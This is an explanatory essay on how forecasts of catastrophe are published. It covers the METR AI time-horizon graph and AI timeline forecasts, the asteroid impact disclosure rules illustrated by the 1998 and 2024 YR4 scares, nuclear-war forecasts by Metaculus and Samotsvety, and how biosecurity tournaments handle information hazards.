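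The note also explains why forecasts based on the graph differ so much. Its author expects the horizon to double faster and faster at some point, but nobody has much data on when or by how much. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing that one assumption could move the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The group later said the method had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods in August 2026, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which is somewhat reassuring, although the same authors chose the settings for each.

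Some critics object to what people have claimed about the graph. *The latest AI scaling graph*, on the psychologist Gary Marcus's blog, accepts that METR's paper made no claim about tasks in general, but criticizes social media posts that did. Others object to the tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like real work. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and the article argues that METR should have made this its main result.

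Statisticians have found that the trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps look the same on the graph.

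OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since reported estimated success rates for agents on the company's internal research tasks, which are closer to real work. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The October horizon is less than half the one METR had measured for Opus 4.5 almost a year earlier.

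The same rough calculation shows how much the 50% threshold matters. At 80% success, the horizon would have grown only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two data points per month are far too few to trust the 80% figures, but Ramez Naam similarly found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or AI 2027 would predict. A 50% threshold may be enough for a researcher who can try ten ideas and keep the five that work, but somebody who wants AI to check its own work before a rocket launch should care about a threshold well above 80%.

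METR has warned since May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article, which summarizes one in *MIT Technology Review*, notes that people often misinterpreted the original graph. It also gives the graph's original doubling time as four months, whereas METR's January note puts the long-run figure at six to seven months. Four months is closer to the recent pace, since the same note reports that horizons grew about sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months.

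### Whether to publish AI timelines at all

Some people think that forecasters should keep short AI timelines to themselves. Their most serious worry is that predicting superhuman AI within a few years will make companies and governments rush to get it first. AI 2027 did reach people in power. Vice-President JD Vance seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the arms race with China. That is too little to show that the scenario changed American policy, and its warning about a race might also have made racing less attractive. AI companies hardly needed a forecast to make them hurry, because they were already openly trying to automate their own research. A forecast is more likely to affect a government that had not been paying attention, and could push it towards either racing or regulation.

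A detailed forecast may also help developers by revealing which approaches are working. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's report, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is plausible for details of how a company trains its models or uses them in research, but it hardly applies to a forecast's median date.

Another objection is that people quibble over dates. In January 2026 newspapers discussed whether Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date for an AI catastrophe, when they could have asked whether anybody would be ready by 2030. A government that needs five years to prepare was already late under either of his median forecasts. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a good plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

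Withholding the date would not remove this problem, because people would then argue about what "soon" means. It would also make preparation harder to justify. Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. It would be hard to ask companies to give up billions of dollars because of an unpublished forecast.

The best argument for publishing is what happened to the 2025 model. Its release let outsiders find its mistakes, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Kokotajlo's career shows how much can stay private. While he worked at OpenAI, he was limited in what he could say publicly about the future of AI, and the sequel to his 2021 post did not appear until he had left.

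OpenAI now says that laboratories should have to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Forecasters could then check their models against more than the redacted evidence of one company. Naam hardly used Anthropic's data in his criticism because Anthropic had released nothing as detailed as OpenAI had. On balance, there is a strong case for publishing probabilities and methods, but a weaker one for publishing every internal measurement, because those measurements are more likely to help a competitor.

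### Dates in titles and dates without probabilities

A year in a forecast's title is memorable and makes the scenario concrete. It also exposes the authors to ridicule if they are wrong, which gives them a reason to take care. A title that gave a median between 2028 and 2031 instead of a single year would have been more accurate, but the vice-president probably wouldn't have mentioned it.

In April 2025, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from the AI safety institute MIRI, predicted a backlash. The reviewer wished the authors had predicted it more visibly, since they had put their warning in places such as a footnote. The reviewer added that nobody associated with the project was even 95% sure of transformative AI within 20 years, which readers could not have guessed from the title *AI 2027* alone.

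The November update has made the title *AI 2027* look better, but a title should reflect what the forecasters believed when they published it. In April 2025, Lifland's median was four years after 2027. A subtitle such as "our most likely year, though we expect it to take longer" would have been easy to add. The group has since published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, connected with the international agreement it wants. Readers who compare the two titles might conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years, but its authors now expect AI sooner than they did in 2025.

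Anthropic made a different kind of mistake in 2025, when it said that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 but not how likely it thought that was. "Expect" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. A miss would be a serious error if Anthropic meant 95%, but readers could learn little about its judgement from a miss if it meant 55%, because a miss would then be almost as likely as a success.

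Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make Anthropic's prediction checkable. The AI safety organisation gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had said what should happen along the way. The post proposed a definition of powerful AI, described what progress before 2027 would have to look like, and put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

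That estimate predates the surge of late 2026 and may now look too low, but it is easy to score once the definition is fixed. Under the Brier score, Redwood's penalty would be 0.0036 if powerful AI did not arrive in time and 0.88 if it did. To score Anthropic's forecast the same way, we would first have to guess what probability it had in mind.

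## How asteroid impact forecasts are released

AI forecasters mostly decide for themselves how to announce a result, but astronomers who forecast asteroid impacts have written rules, which they began to draw up after an embarrassing mistake in 1998. The rules had their most serious test in early 2025, when astronomers briefly estimated a 3.1% chance that an asteroid large enough to devastate a city would hit the Earth.

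### The scare of March 1998

On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to the Earth on 26 October 2028. Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects the world's asteroid observations. His best estimate of the miss distance was 46,000 km, about an eighth of the way to the Moon, and he told the press that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question". An asteroid that size could kill hundreds of millions of people, so the story made headlines around the world.

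Marsden gave no probability, but other astronomers worked one out from his words. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, explains that they compared the Earth with a circle as wide as the stated uncertainty, which implied at least a 0.1% chance of a collision. But the asteroid's possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times longer than it was wide, and the strip missed the Earth completely. Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory confirmed this within 15 minutes of receiving Marsden's latest data.

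They could have done so before the announcement, but Marsden usually withheld new observations for a month, and he had not asked any outside scientist to check his result. That evening two colleagues asked him to publish a correction, and he refused. He changed his forecast late the next day, after astronomers found the asteroid on photographs from 1990. The photographs showed that it would miss Earth by nearly a million kilometres.

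Many journalists credited the old photographs with ruling out a collision, and Sawyer reported in *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System* that most astronomers thought the scientific process had worked as it should. Chapman (1998) objects in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* that the observations available by late December 1997 had already ruled one out. Chapman was not neutral, since he had pleaded with Marsden during the scare to compare notes with Yeomans. But Karri Muinonen, an astronomer in Helsinki, later reached the same conclusion by a different method.

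Marsden's associate Daniel Green told Sawyer that their job was to alert astronomers who could make more observations. A forecaster may indeed need publicity to get the data that would settle a forecast. But it was a weak excuse here, because the close approach was 30 years away and Marsden could have telephoned the few observers most likely to help.

Chapman also thought the correction was overconfident. When Yeomans told colleagues that the chance was "zero", a software error was causing the strip to be plotted at right angles to its true direction. Chodas calculated a chance of less than one in 10^300, but the chance that somebody has made a mistake is always far larger than that. Chapman therefore considers it irresponsible to insist on calculated odds smaller than about one in a billion, which is good advice for anyone forecasting a rare catastrophe.

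### A hold or a review

Within three months, American astronomers and NASA had proposed interim guidelines. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who Plays Paul Revere When a Comet Is Coming?*, an astronomer who found a possible impact would first tell only colleagues, who would have 48 hours to check it. NASA wanted another 24 hours' notice before any public announcement. Astronomers generally accepted the first delay but not the second. Gareth Williams, deputy director of the Minor Planet Center, said observers abroad were "aghast" that an American institution would try to corner the information.

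Only the first delay makes the forecast more accurate. The second gives officials a day's notice, so they aren't surprised and may answer the public's questions better, but people who later learn of the wait may suspect a cover-up.

Even a delay for checking can arouse suspicion. In early 1999 Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa and his colleagues calculated that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about one chance in a billion of hitting the Earth several decades later. Milani wanted to show how to handle such a result responsibly, so he gave other specialists two weeks to review it and then put the paper on his website without publicity. In April the moderator of an online newsletter found the paper and alleged a cover-up, and newspapers around the world took up the story.

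The International Astronomical Union's *Position Statement* (2001) keeps the review but drops the advance notice to NASA. The procedure is voluntary, though the union encourages astronomers to use it for any risk above a certain level. Before publishing anything, the astronomer sends a team of five specialists and several of the union's officers the prediction, all the data and enough detail to repeat the calculation. The reviewers keep it confidential, check it for technical accuracy and normally reply within 72 hours.

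If the reviewers agree that the risk is significant enough, the union posts its own announcement, but only after the author has published. If they disagree with the author or with one another, the author receives their comments in confidence and can revise the work. The author is free to publish at any time and in any manner, whatever the reviewers conclude.

The reviewers can therefore catch a mistake but have no veto, so nothing in the procedure would have stopped an astronomer as confident as Marsden from going ahead alone. Chapman expected pressure from colleagues and funding agencies to make the voluntary rule effective.

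Some cases leave too little time for a 72-hour review. In January 2004, astronomers dismissed a false alarm in less than half a day, largely through unofficial contacts, according to an account on SpaceRef. In October 2008, astronomers discovered a very small asteroid, 2008 TC3, only 21 hours before it hit the atmosphere. Many of them announced the impact at once, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory correctly predicted where it would happen.

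### The Palermo and Torino scales

The union uses the Palermo scale to decide which predictions deserve a review. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) proposed the scale so that specialists could compare the many possible impacts their software was finding. It compares the probability of a predicted impact with the background risk, the chance that some object at least as large will hit the Earth before the same date. The score is log₁₀(P / fT), where P is the probability of the predicted impact, f is the average number of impacts per year by objects at least as large, and T is the number of years until the date.

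Suppose objects of a certain size hit the Earth once in 10,000 years on average, and a newly found one might hit in ten years. The background risk over those ten years is 0.1%. A 0.1% chance of impact scores 0, a 1% chance scores 1, and a 0.001% chance scores −2. The union encourages a review at 0 or above, which means the new object is at least as dangerous as all others of its size combined.

The Torino scale is for the public. Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised it, and astronomers adopted it at a meeting in Turin in 1999. It combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do, and gives a whole number from 0 to 10. CNEOS's *Torino Scale*, a page from the NASA centre that calculates impact risks, groups the levels as follows:

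| Level | Heading | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No hazard | No realistic chance of a collision, or an object too small to matter |
| 1 | Normal | A routine discovery, with a collision extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | Meriting attention by astronomers | At levels 3 and 4, at least a 1% chance of local or regional destruction |
| 5–7 | Threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional or global disaster |
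| 8–10 | Certain collisions | Local, regional or global destruction |

Levels 2 to 4 of the Torino scale originally had the heading "meriting concern". Astronomers changed it because critics said the scale was frightening people, as Binzel admits in *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* (MIT News). Yeomans also complained that the public saw NASA predict an impact and withdraw the prediction the next day, which hurt the agency's credibility (Adler, 2005, *Impact risk scale revised*). The revision, announced in April 2005, kept the same calculations, but its wording emphasises that further observations will very probably reduce the level to 0.

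The added sentence is true and useful. The new heading is more debatable, because it is a judgment about how interested people should be. Experiments on framing suggest that such wording can change how large a risk seems without changing the estimate. Astronomers discussed the revision among themselves for nearly a year, but that does not replace testing it on the public. The heading also fits awkwardly with the text for levels 3 and 4, which says the public should pay attention too if the encounter is less than ten years away.

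Marsden thought a meaningful scale had to reflect the uncertainty of the orbit, so he proposed a different measure, the time astronomers had tracked an object divided by the time left until the possible impact. He proposed ignoring any case with a ratio below 0.01. That rule would have excluded the asteroid that caused the 2025 alarm for the first four weeks astronomers tracked it. The rule would prevent many false alarms, but it doesn't account for the object's size or its chance of hitting Earth.

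A 2014 workshop of the International Asteroid Warning Network (2016), a group of observatories and space agencies whose creation the United Nations recommended, found that probabilistic scales are of limited value to non-experts. It proposed a scale that would describe the effects of an impact without giving its probability. That might help people picture the damage, but they would still need a probability to decide whether to worry.

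### Today's arrangement

Observatories send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which shares them with three groups that independently calculate impact risks: NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS) in California, the European Space Agency's coordination centre in Italy, and NEODyS, also in Italy. Their software checks known asteroids for possible impacts over roughly the next century, and the groups post the results on public risk lists. Most cases appear there without an announcement, and journalists can decide which ones are newsworthy.

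The one exception, according to Milani and Valsecchi's *Whom should we call?* (2015), is that the groups verify a case before posting it if it scores above −2 on the Palermo scale, meaning that it is more than 1% as likely as the background risk. Milani and Valsecchi think keeping such a case secret for long would be impossible, because the follow-up observations must come from astronomers all over the world, whom no single organisation controls. They also think trying would be dangerous, because it would encourage conspiracy theories.

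When an object more than 10 metres across has a greater than 1% chance of hitting the Earth, the International Asteroid Warning Network informs the United Nations, which informs its member states. If the object is also more than 50 metres across and could hit within 50 years, a separate group of space agencies considers whether to plan a mission.

NASA's own instructions, *Notification and Communications Regarding Potential Near-Earth Object Threats* (2017), list the American officials to notify in order, starting with the National Security Council. They also require the agency to tell the public about the threat, "including uncertainties". But NASA no longer insists on being told first. In January 2025 the public risk lists showed the new danger level a day before the agency sent formal notices to the rest of the government.

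### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A NASA-funded telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth. The three groups soon found a small chance that it would hit on 22 December 2032. Astronomers estimated its width at 40 to 90 metres, enough for severe blast damage up to 50 km from the point of impact. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, NASA's review of the episode, gives most of these figures:

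| Date | Chance of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | The groups found a possible impact in 2032 |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | The estimate from CNEOS was still rising |
| 27 January | just over 1% | The asteroid reached level 3 on the Torino scale |
| 29 January | 1.3% | The warning network issued its notice |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate from CNEOS peaked |
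| 20 February | below 1% | New observations had ruled out most impact paths |
| 24 February | 0.004% | The network gave the all-clear |

The groups did not always agree. Their first estimates were within 20% of one another, but that was enough for the two Italian-based groups to put the asteroid at level 1 while CNEOS left it at 0. In late January, CNEOS put the chance of impact at about 0.5%, NEODyS at 0.89% and the European centre at 0.99%, just under the threshold for an international notice. The estimates differed partly because some observatories had used old star catalogues or had not reported their margins of error, so each group had to decide how much to trust their data.

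Specialists from the three groups met on 22 and 23 January to compare their work. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, records that they accepted minor differences but agreed that "1% should be crossed at the same time". All three groups' estimates passed 1% on 27 January. At a later meeting of the International Asteroid Warning Network, the European agency's Richard Moissl praised the decision to settle the discrepancies before posting (*IAWN Meeting Notes*, 2025).

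This avoided a confusing week in which one agency might have declared an official threat and another might not. It also hid the experts' twofold disagreement, which was a good indication of how uncertain the estimate was. Waiting a few days did no harm because the possible impact was almost eight years away. For a hazard that could strike sooner, forecasters would do better to publish all three numbers.

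### Why the odds rose and then collapsed

Journalists kept asking NASA why the odds were changing. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip a million kilometres long, the Earth covers 12,700 km of it, and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1.3%. When new observations rule out half the strip, the chance doubles to 2.5% if the Earth is in the remaining half and falls to zero if it isn't.

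Each of these is equally likely, so the average is still 1.3%. The odds for an asteroid that is going to miss can therefore double several times before they fall to zero. In this example, one asteroid in four would reach 5% and one in 16 would reach 20%, and four-fifths of those reaching 20% would still miss. In reality, the middle of the strip is more likely than the ends, so the odds fall over several days instead of all at once.

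A properly calculated impact probability already allows for everything the next observations might show. A rise from 1.3% to 2.5% means that an impact now looks more likely, but it doesn't mean that another rise will follow. People who have watched the odds double may mistakenly expect them to keep doubling.

In mid-January Davide Farnocchia, who calculated the orbit for CNEOS, told NASA that the probability of impact would probably pass 1% in the following weeks. He had simulated future observations and found a 70% chance of this. That figure is surprisingly high because it implies that the chance of impact was already at least 0.7% (70% of 1%), yet CNEOS's estimate was only 0.55% as late as 21 January. Perhaps the simulation and the public estimate treated the observations differently. Either way, NASA's managers knew that a rise was likely, and the public would have found it less alarming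 if they had known too.

The network included such a warning in its official notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025). It explained that the chance of impact could rise to a couple of tens of percent by early April but was more likely to drop below 1%. It also gave the chance of a miss, almost 99%, and the dates when astronomers would have new information. Few forecasters on other subjects tell readers how much their estimates are likely to change, though many could.

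The network ended the episode with a *Final Notification* (2025), sent to the same recipients as the first. The rules require this second notice when the chance of an Earth impact falls below 1%, so nobody has to decide whether to announce the reduced risk. The rules do not cover the Moon, and the network had no instructions to monitor lunar impacts, although the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon had risen to 4.3% by June 2025.

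### What NASA chose not to publicise

NASA left its early analysis of how to deflect or destroy the asteroid out of its public messages because it expected the danger to disappear. It also left out the impact corridor, the narrow band of the Earth's surface where the asteroid might land. NASA thought a map of the corridor would mislead people by omitting the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. Astronomers had also kept the corridor private for Apophis, a larger asteroid that in 2004 briefly had a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth.

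The official notice named only broad regions, including northern South America, Africa and South Asia. But anyone with the right skills could calculate the corridor from public data, and an amateur put a fairly accurate version online. A newspaper then redrew it so that it crossed several other countries, and some smaller papers copied the mistake. The error supports NASA's fear that people would misuse a map, but withholding the official one did not keep maps out of the press. Editors could have checked their maps against an official one, published with a prominent note that about 98% of the possible paths missed the Earth.

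The European agency gave its speakers sound advice. It told them to share known facts openly, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. It also told them to explain that the data were still sparse and more were coming.

NASA's silence about deflection is harder to defend. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses*, Patrick Michel, who leads a European mission to test deflection, says that a successful attempt was "not infeasible" but would have left no room for error. He adds that "we didn't really say" this to the public, because experts were confident that the risk would go away. In simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one spacecraft could push a 90-metre asteroid off course by crashing into it, but the push would need ten years to take effect, and only eight were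 left.

NASA and the other space agencies decided that mission planning could wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May. This was reasonable because the odds of an impact were probably about to drop sharply, but it used up several months of a schedule that was already too short. The agencies could have told taxpayers both that the asteroid would probably miss and that stopping it would be very difficult if it did not.

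### How far to trust the verdict

Borzych considers the episode generally a public relations success. He was an Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the NASA office that coordinated the response, and the office's current and former heads asked him to write the review. He interviewed 36 experts and reviewed about 900 emails but did not survey the public. He examined 70 major articles and found that they gave NASA and its partners substantial credit. That is evidence of good publicity, but it doesn't show whether readers understood what a 3% chance meant.

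The review is still valuable because it reports failures openly. NASA staff needed their superiors' approval to post a summary online, and the European agency published more information sooner. A few journalists wrongly concluded that NASA was not involved. CNEOS suggested approving a list of basic facts in advance, such as the current probability, the estimated size and the Torino level, so that staff could release them at once.

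The most important lesson may be that quicker measurements would shorten a scare more than any change to the Torino scale. NASA's Goldstone radar could have measured the asteroid's position precisely until 29 December, and might have prevented the whole alarm, but its three operators were on holiday and nobody had told them that the object mattered. By the time CNEOS confirmed level 1, it was too late. The larger Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020, could have given astronomers within a week the accuracy that took months with telescopes. NASA and its partners have since tried out automatic alerts for level 1 objects.

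The sharp drop in the odds also doesn't prove that the 3.1% was correct, since about 31 in 32 asteroids with a 3.1% chance of impact should miss. Farnocchia estimates that asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years. Only one in 100 forecasts of 1% should come true, so even if astronomers found every such asteroid, they would see a 1% case about once in 50 years. Nobody will live long enough to compare these forecasts with the impacts that follow, but astronomers can check whether each new observation falls where the earlier orbit predicted.

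### An easy case

Asteroids are probably the easiest dangerous subject to forecast in public. An asteroid doesn't change course in response to a forecast, and no attacker can use the forecast to do harm. Experts agree about the physics, so three groups can work from the same data and find one another's mistakes. Nobody is to blame for an asteroid either, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had reactors to defend when it withheld its accident figures.

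New data also lowered the estimated chance of impact to 0.004% less than a month after the notice, nearly eight years before the asteroid might have hit. A forecaster who puts the yearly chance of a bioterrorist attack at 1% has no comparable way to rule out the danger within a month. The estimate may stay at 1% for years, and there may never be an all-clear. People may then grow tired of the warning, and research on false alarms suggests this danger is real, though disputed.

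Even with asteroids, nobody has yet tested the rules on a hard case. If 2024 YR4 had faded from view in the spring of 2025 with a 10% chance of impact, astronomers could not have seen it again until June 2028. People in Lagos and Mumbai, both in the corridor, would have lived with that forecast for three years. Their governments would have needed the map and deflection plans that NASA had withheld, and would have had to decide whether to pay for a mission against an asteroid that would probably miss.

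## Estimates of catastrophe from tournaments, surveys, markets and governments

Nobody can calculate the odds of a nuclear war or an engineered epidemic from measurements, as astronomers can for an asteroid impact. Published estimates come from the judgement of tournament forecasters, surveyed experts, market traders, and officials with access to secret information. How well readers can check an estimate depends on what the publisher releases with it.

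### Forecasting nuclear war in public

In June 2021 the research organisation Rethink Priorities and the forecasting platform Metaculus opened a tournament on nuclear risk that anyone could join. Rethink Priorities (2021) did not mention information hazards in its announcement, although the topics included escalation and targeting. According to Metaculus' *Szilard Contest FAQ*, the forecasts were available to everyone. The organisers thought a number alone might not help anyone decide what to do, so they also offered a prize for essays that used the forecasts in an argument. They planned to send some of the material directly to decision-makers.

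After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus made the tournament private, and had reopened it by mid-June. In *Nuclear Risk Tournament* (2021), Metaculus says it wanted to review and strengthen its security now that the subject was attracting more attention. It seems to have worried more about the platform's safety than about what an attacker might learn from the forecasts.

Metaculus also recruited 13 of its best forecasters for a confidential project on the war, then published their median forecasts and the reasoning behind most of them. Metaculus (2022) gives these figures, as of 24 March, for events before the end of that year:

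| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% |
| Russia detonates a nuclear weapon anywhere, including in a test | 11% |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills somebody outside Russia | 2% |
| A nuclear weapon explodes in Ukraine | at most 1% |
| The United States and Russia fight a full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |

"Full-scale" meant that each side launched at least 100 warheads, so a war with 50 on each side would not have counted. The "at most 1%" is also less informative than it looks, because on every question except the one about full-scale war, forecasters could not enter a number below 1%, and many of them thought the true probability was lower. Like Sherman Kent's table of probability words, the scale did not cover the low probabilities of the worst events.

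Because Metaculus published its reasoning, readers could argue with it. The forecasters thought a false alarm was more likely to lead to full-scale war than deliberate escalation was, and pointed to two dangerous false alarms in the previous 50 years, a rate of 4% a year. A reader who counts five such incidents can raise that rate. Readers could also catch mistakes, such as the report's summary putting the chance of warheads going to Belarus at 30% instead of 35%. One reader offered to bet against that forecast.

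### Whether to leave London

In March 2022, Sempere, Lifland and Yagudin asked eight forecasters, members of a group called Samotsvety and a few outsiders, for the chance that someone who stayed in London would die in a nuclear explosion within a month. The combined answer was 24 micromorts, or 24 chances in a million, and they did not recommend leaving.

They published the steps behind the number, and so Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear policy at the think tank New America, could answer them step by step:

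| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not managed to leave | 25% | 70% |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% |
| Chance of death from staying for the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Scoblic's result is about 15 times higher. As the table shows, the two sides nearly agree on the chance of a nuclear exchange, but the second and third steps together account for a tenfold difference.

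The second step depends on whether leaders could stop a nuclear war once it had started, which strategists have disputed since the early Cold War. Scoblic thought the forecasters had taken a confident position on an open question. They replied that the best guess on a complex issue need not be near 50%, and that both sides would have strong reasons to stop before London and Moscow were destroyed. The disagreement over the third step turned out to be partly a misunderstanding, which nobody could have discovered from the total alone. Scoblic pictured people trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun in Europe, while Samotsvety was thinking of readers who would leave at an earlier warning sign.

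Another reader pointed out that London has almost no missile defence, and the forecaster who had given the lowest chance of a hit said he would raise it from 5% to between 8% and 10%. The group's estimate did not change, because the group had already dropped the highest and lowest forecasts. Including them would have lowered the estimate from 24 micromorts to 3.1, since one person's forecast was close to zero and the averaging method gives such numbers a lot of weight.

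Scoblic also disliked Samotsvety's conversion of 24 micromorts into about ten hours of lost life, which he said "trivializes the apocalypse". He feared that officials would either ignore such abstract numbers or conclude from a 0.067% risk that they need not worry. This is a good reason to write differently for a minister, who must consider what losing a city would do to a country. But the post was for individuals deciding whether to move out for a month, who could usefully compare ten hours with the trouble of moving.

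### What the individual answers reveal

By October the danger looked greater, and Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. This time the group published every forecaster's answers. Those for the coming month were 27%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4%, 2% and 0.1%.

A reader can reproduce the 5.3% by dropping the highest and lowest answers, converting the other five to odds and taking their geometric mean (multiplying them together and taking the fifth root). The ordinary average of all seven answers is 8.2%, and the median is 7%. All three figures are defensible summaries of the same opinions. The group corrected a mistake in its averaging the day after it published, and anyone could check the new result because the individual answers were public.

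The forecasters disagreed much more about what would happen next. Asked for the chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine within a month of a Russian strike, one said 0.001% and another said 30%. The published figure of 2.5% does not show this disagreement. Samotsvety also asked directly for the chance of a nuclear strike on London in October and got 0.066%, over three times the 0.02% it had reached by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The two figures could differ because London could be hit in a war that did not start in Ukraine, but a gap that large suggests that neither is precise.

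None of this would help anyone start a nuclear war. The countries that could start one already have the weapons and the plans, so the steps in a nuclear forecast are much less sensitive than those in a forecast of bioterrorism. Even so, one forecaster gave a probability but left out part of the reasoning, writing that the West would probably answer a Russian strike through other channels "which I won't speculate about publicly".

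Misquotation did more visible damage than any leak. In its October post, Samotsvety credited Scoblic with a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. Scoblic had given 5% for a conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year, and 0.10% for a nuclear exchange within a month. The mistake made his implied risk of a strike on London almost 50 times too high. *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), a forecasting column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had earlier reported Samotsvety's monthly risk of 24 micromorts as a weekly one, making it about four times too high. Both mistakes came from people used to handling probabilities, so a forecaster writing for a less practised audience should state the event and the period every time the number appears.

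### Publishing a total without its pathways

Forecasters have been more guarded about biology. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, made forecasts, discussed them in teams and wrote down their reasons. The institute kept questions about the worst biological catastrophes out of the main tournament because, as it and Williams explain, discussing them might create information hazards. These questions covered pathogens killing a tenth of humanity within five years, or leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Participants answered them only with numbers, in surveys before and after the tournament.

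They did discuss smaller disasters, such as laboratory leaks and biological attacks that killed 1,000 or 100,000 people, and the institute published their arguments in general terms. For example, many doubted that a state would want a weapon it could not aim. The restrictions therefore depended on the size of the catastrophe as well as the amount of technical detail.

The institute was in effect publishing an overall estimate without describing how the catastrophe could happen. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024), in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, give students similar advice. They suggest discussing an imaginary respiratory virus that is as contagious as measles and kills 99% of those it infects, without speculating about the biology that could produce it. They also think it is safe to mention that some companies that make DNA don't screen their orders properly, but not to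 name them.

Their best argument is that knowing the details often would not change what defenders do. Cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that can be adapted quickly would help against many pathogens. Weaknesses in the human body are also much harder to fix than flaws in software.

Bakerlee and Alexanian also try to estimate how much disclosure could add to the risk of catastrophe. They imagine a weapon design that accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over 30 years and that somebody will rediscover in ten years anyway. Publishing it now would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20, which is 50% longer. They conclude that this could add 2.5 percentage points to the 30-year risk of a catastrophe. But the increase would be 2.5% of the total risk. If the total risk is 10%, publishing would add a quarter of a percentage point, a tenth of their figure. Even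 that could be a terrible risk to take for a blog post.

Leaving out the reasons also makes disagreements hard to explain. After the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, while the median of the seven remaining biological experts was 1.01%, about 84 times as high. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and biological attacks. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their total with their forecasts for particular causes, or that the experts may have been thinking of causes the tournament had not asked about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. Without written reasons, nobody can tell which explanation is right. Scoblic and Samotsvety had a smaller disagreement and could trace most of it to two steps.

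A forecaster could recover some of this without publishing dangerous instructions. The institute already separated engineered pathogens from natural ones, and it could also ask for separate totals for accidents, states and terrorists. A few trusted reviewers could read the forecasters' reasons in confidence and report whether the groups disagreed about what is technically possible or about who would want to do it.

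### Checking a forecast before the catastrophe

Extinction forecasts are also weak because nobody would survive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so ordinary scoring gives forecasters a reason to enter a very low number. The tournament avoided this problem on its long-range questions by rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say. That gives them a reason to take care, but it can also reward a group for sharing the same mistake.

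The condition in a conditional forecast can be tested before the outcome. In the institute's later epidemic survey, the experts' 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI matching top virologists on a test, which most participants did not expect before 2030. But according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done this by April 2025. That met the condition, although experts who learned how easily it was met might have wanted to revise their estimate.

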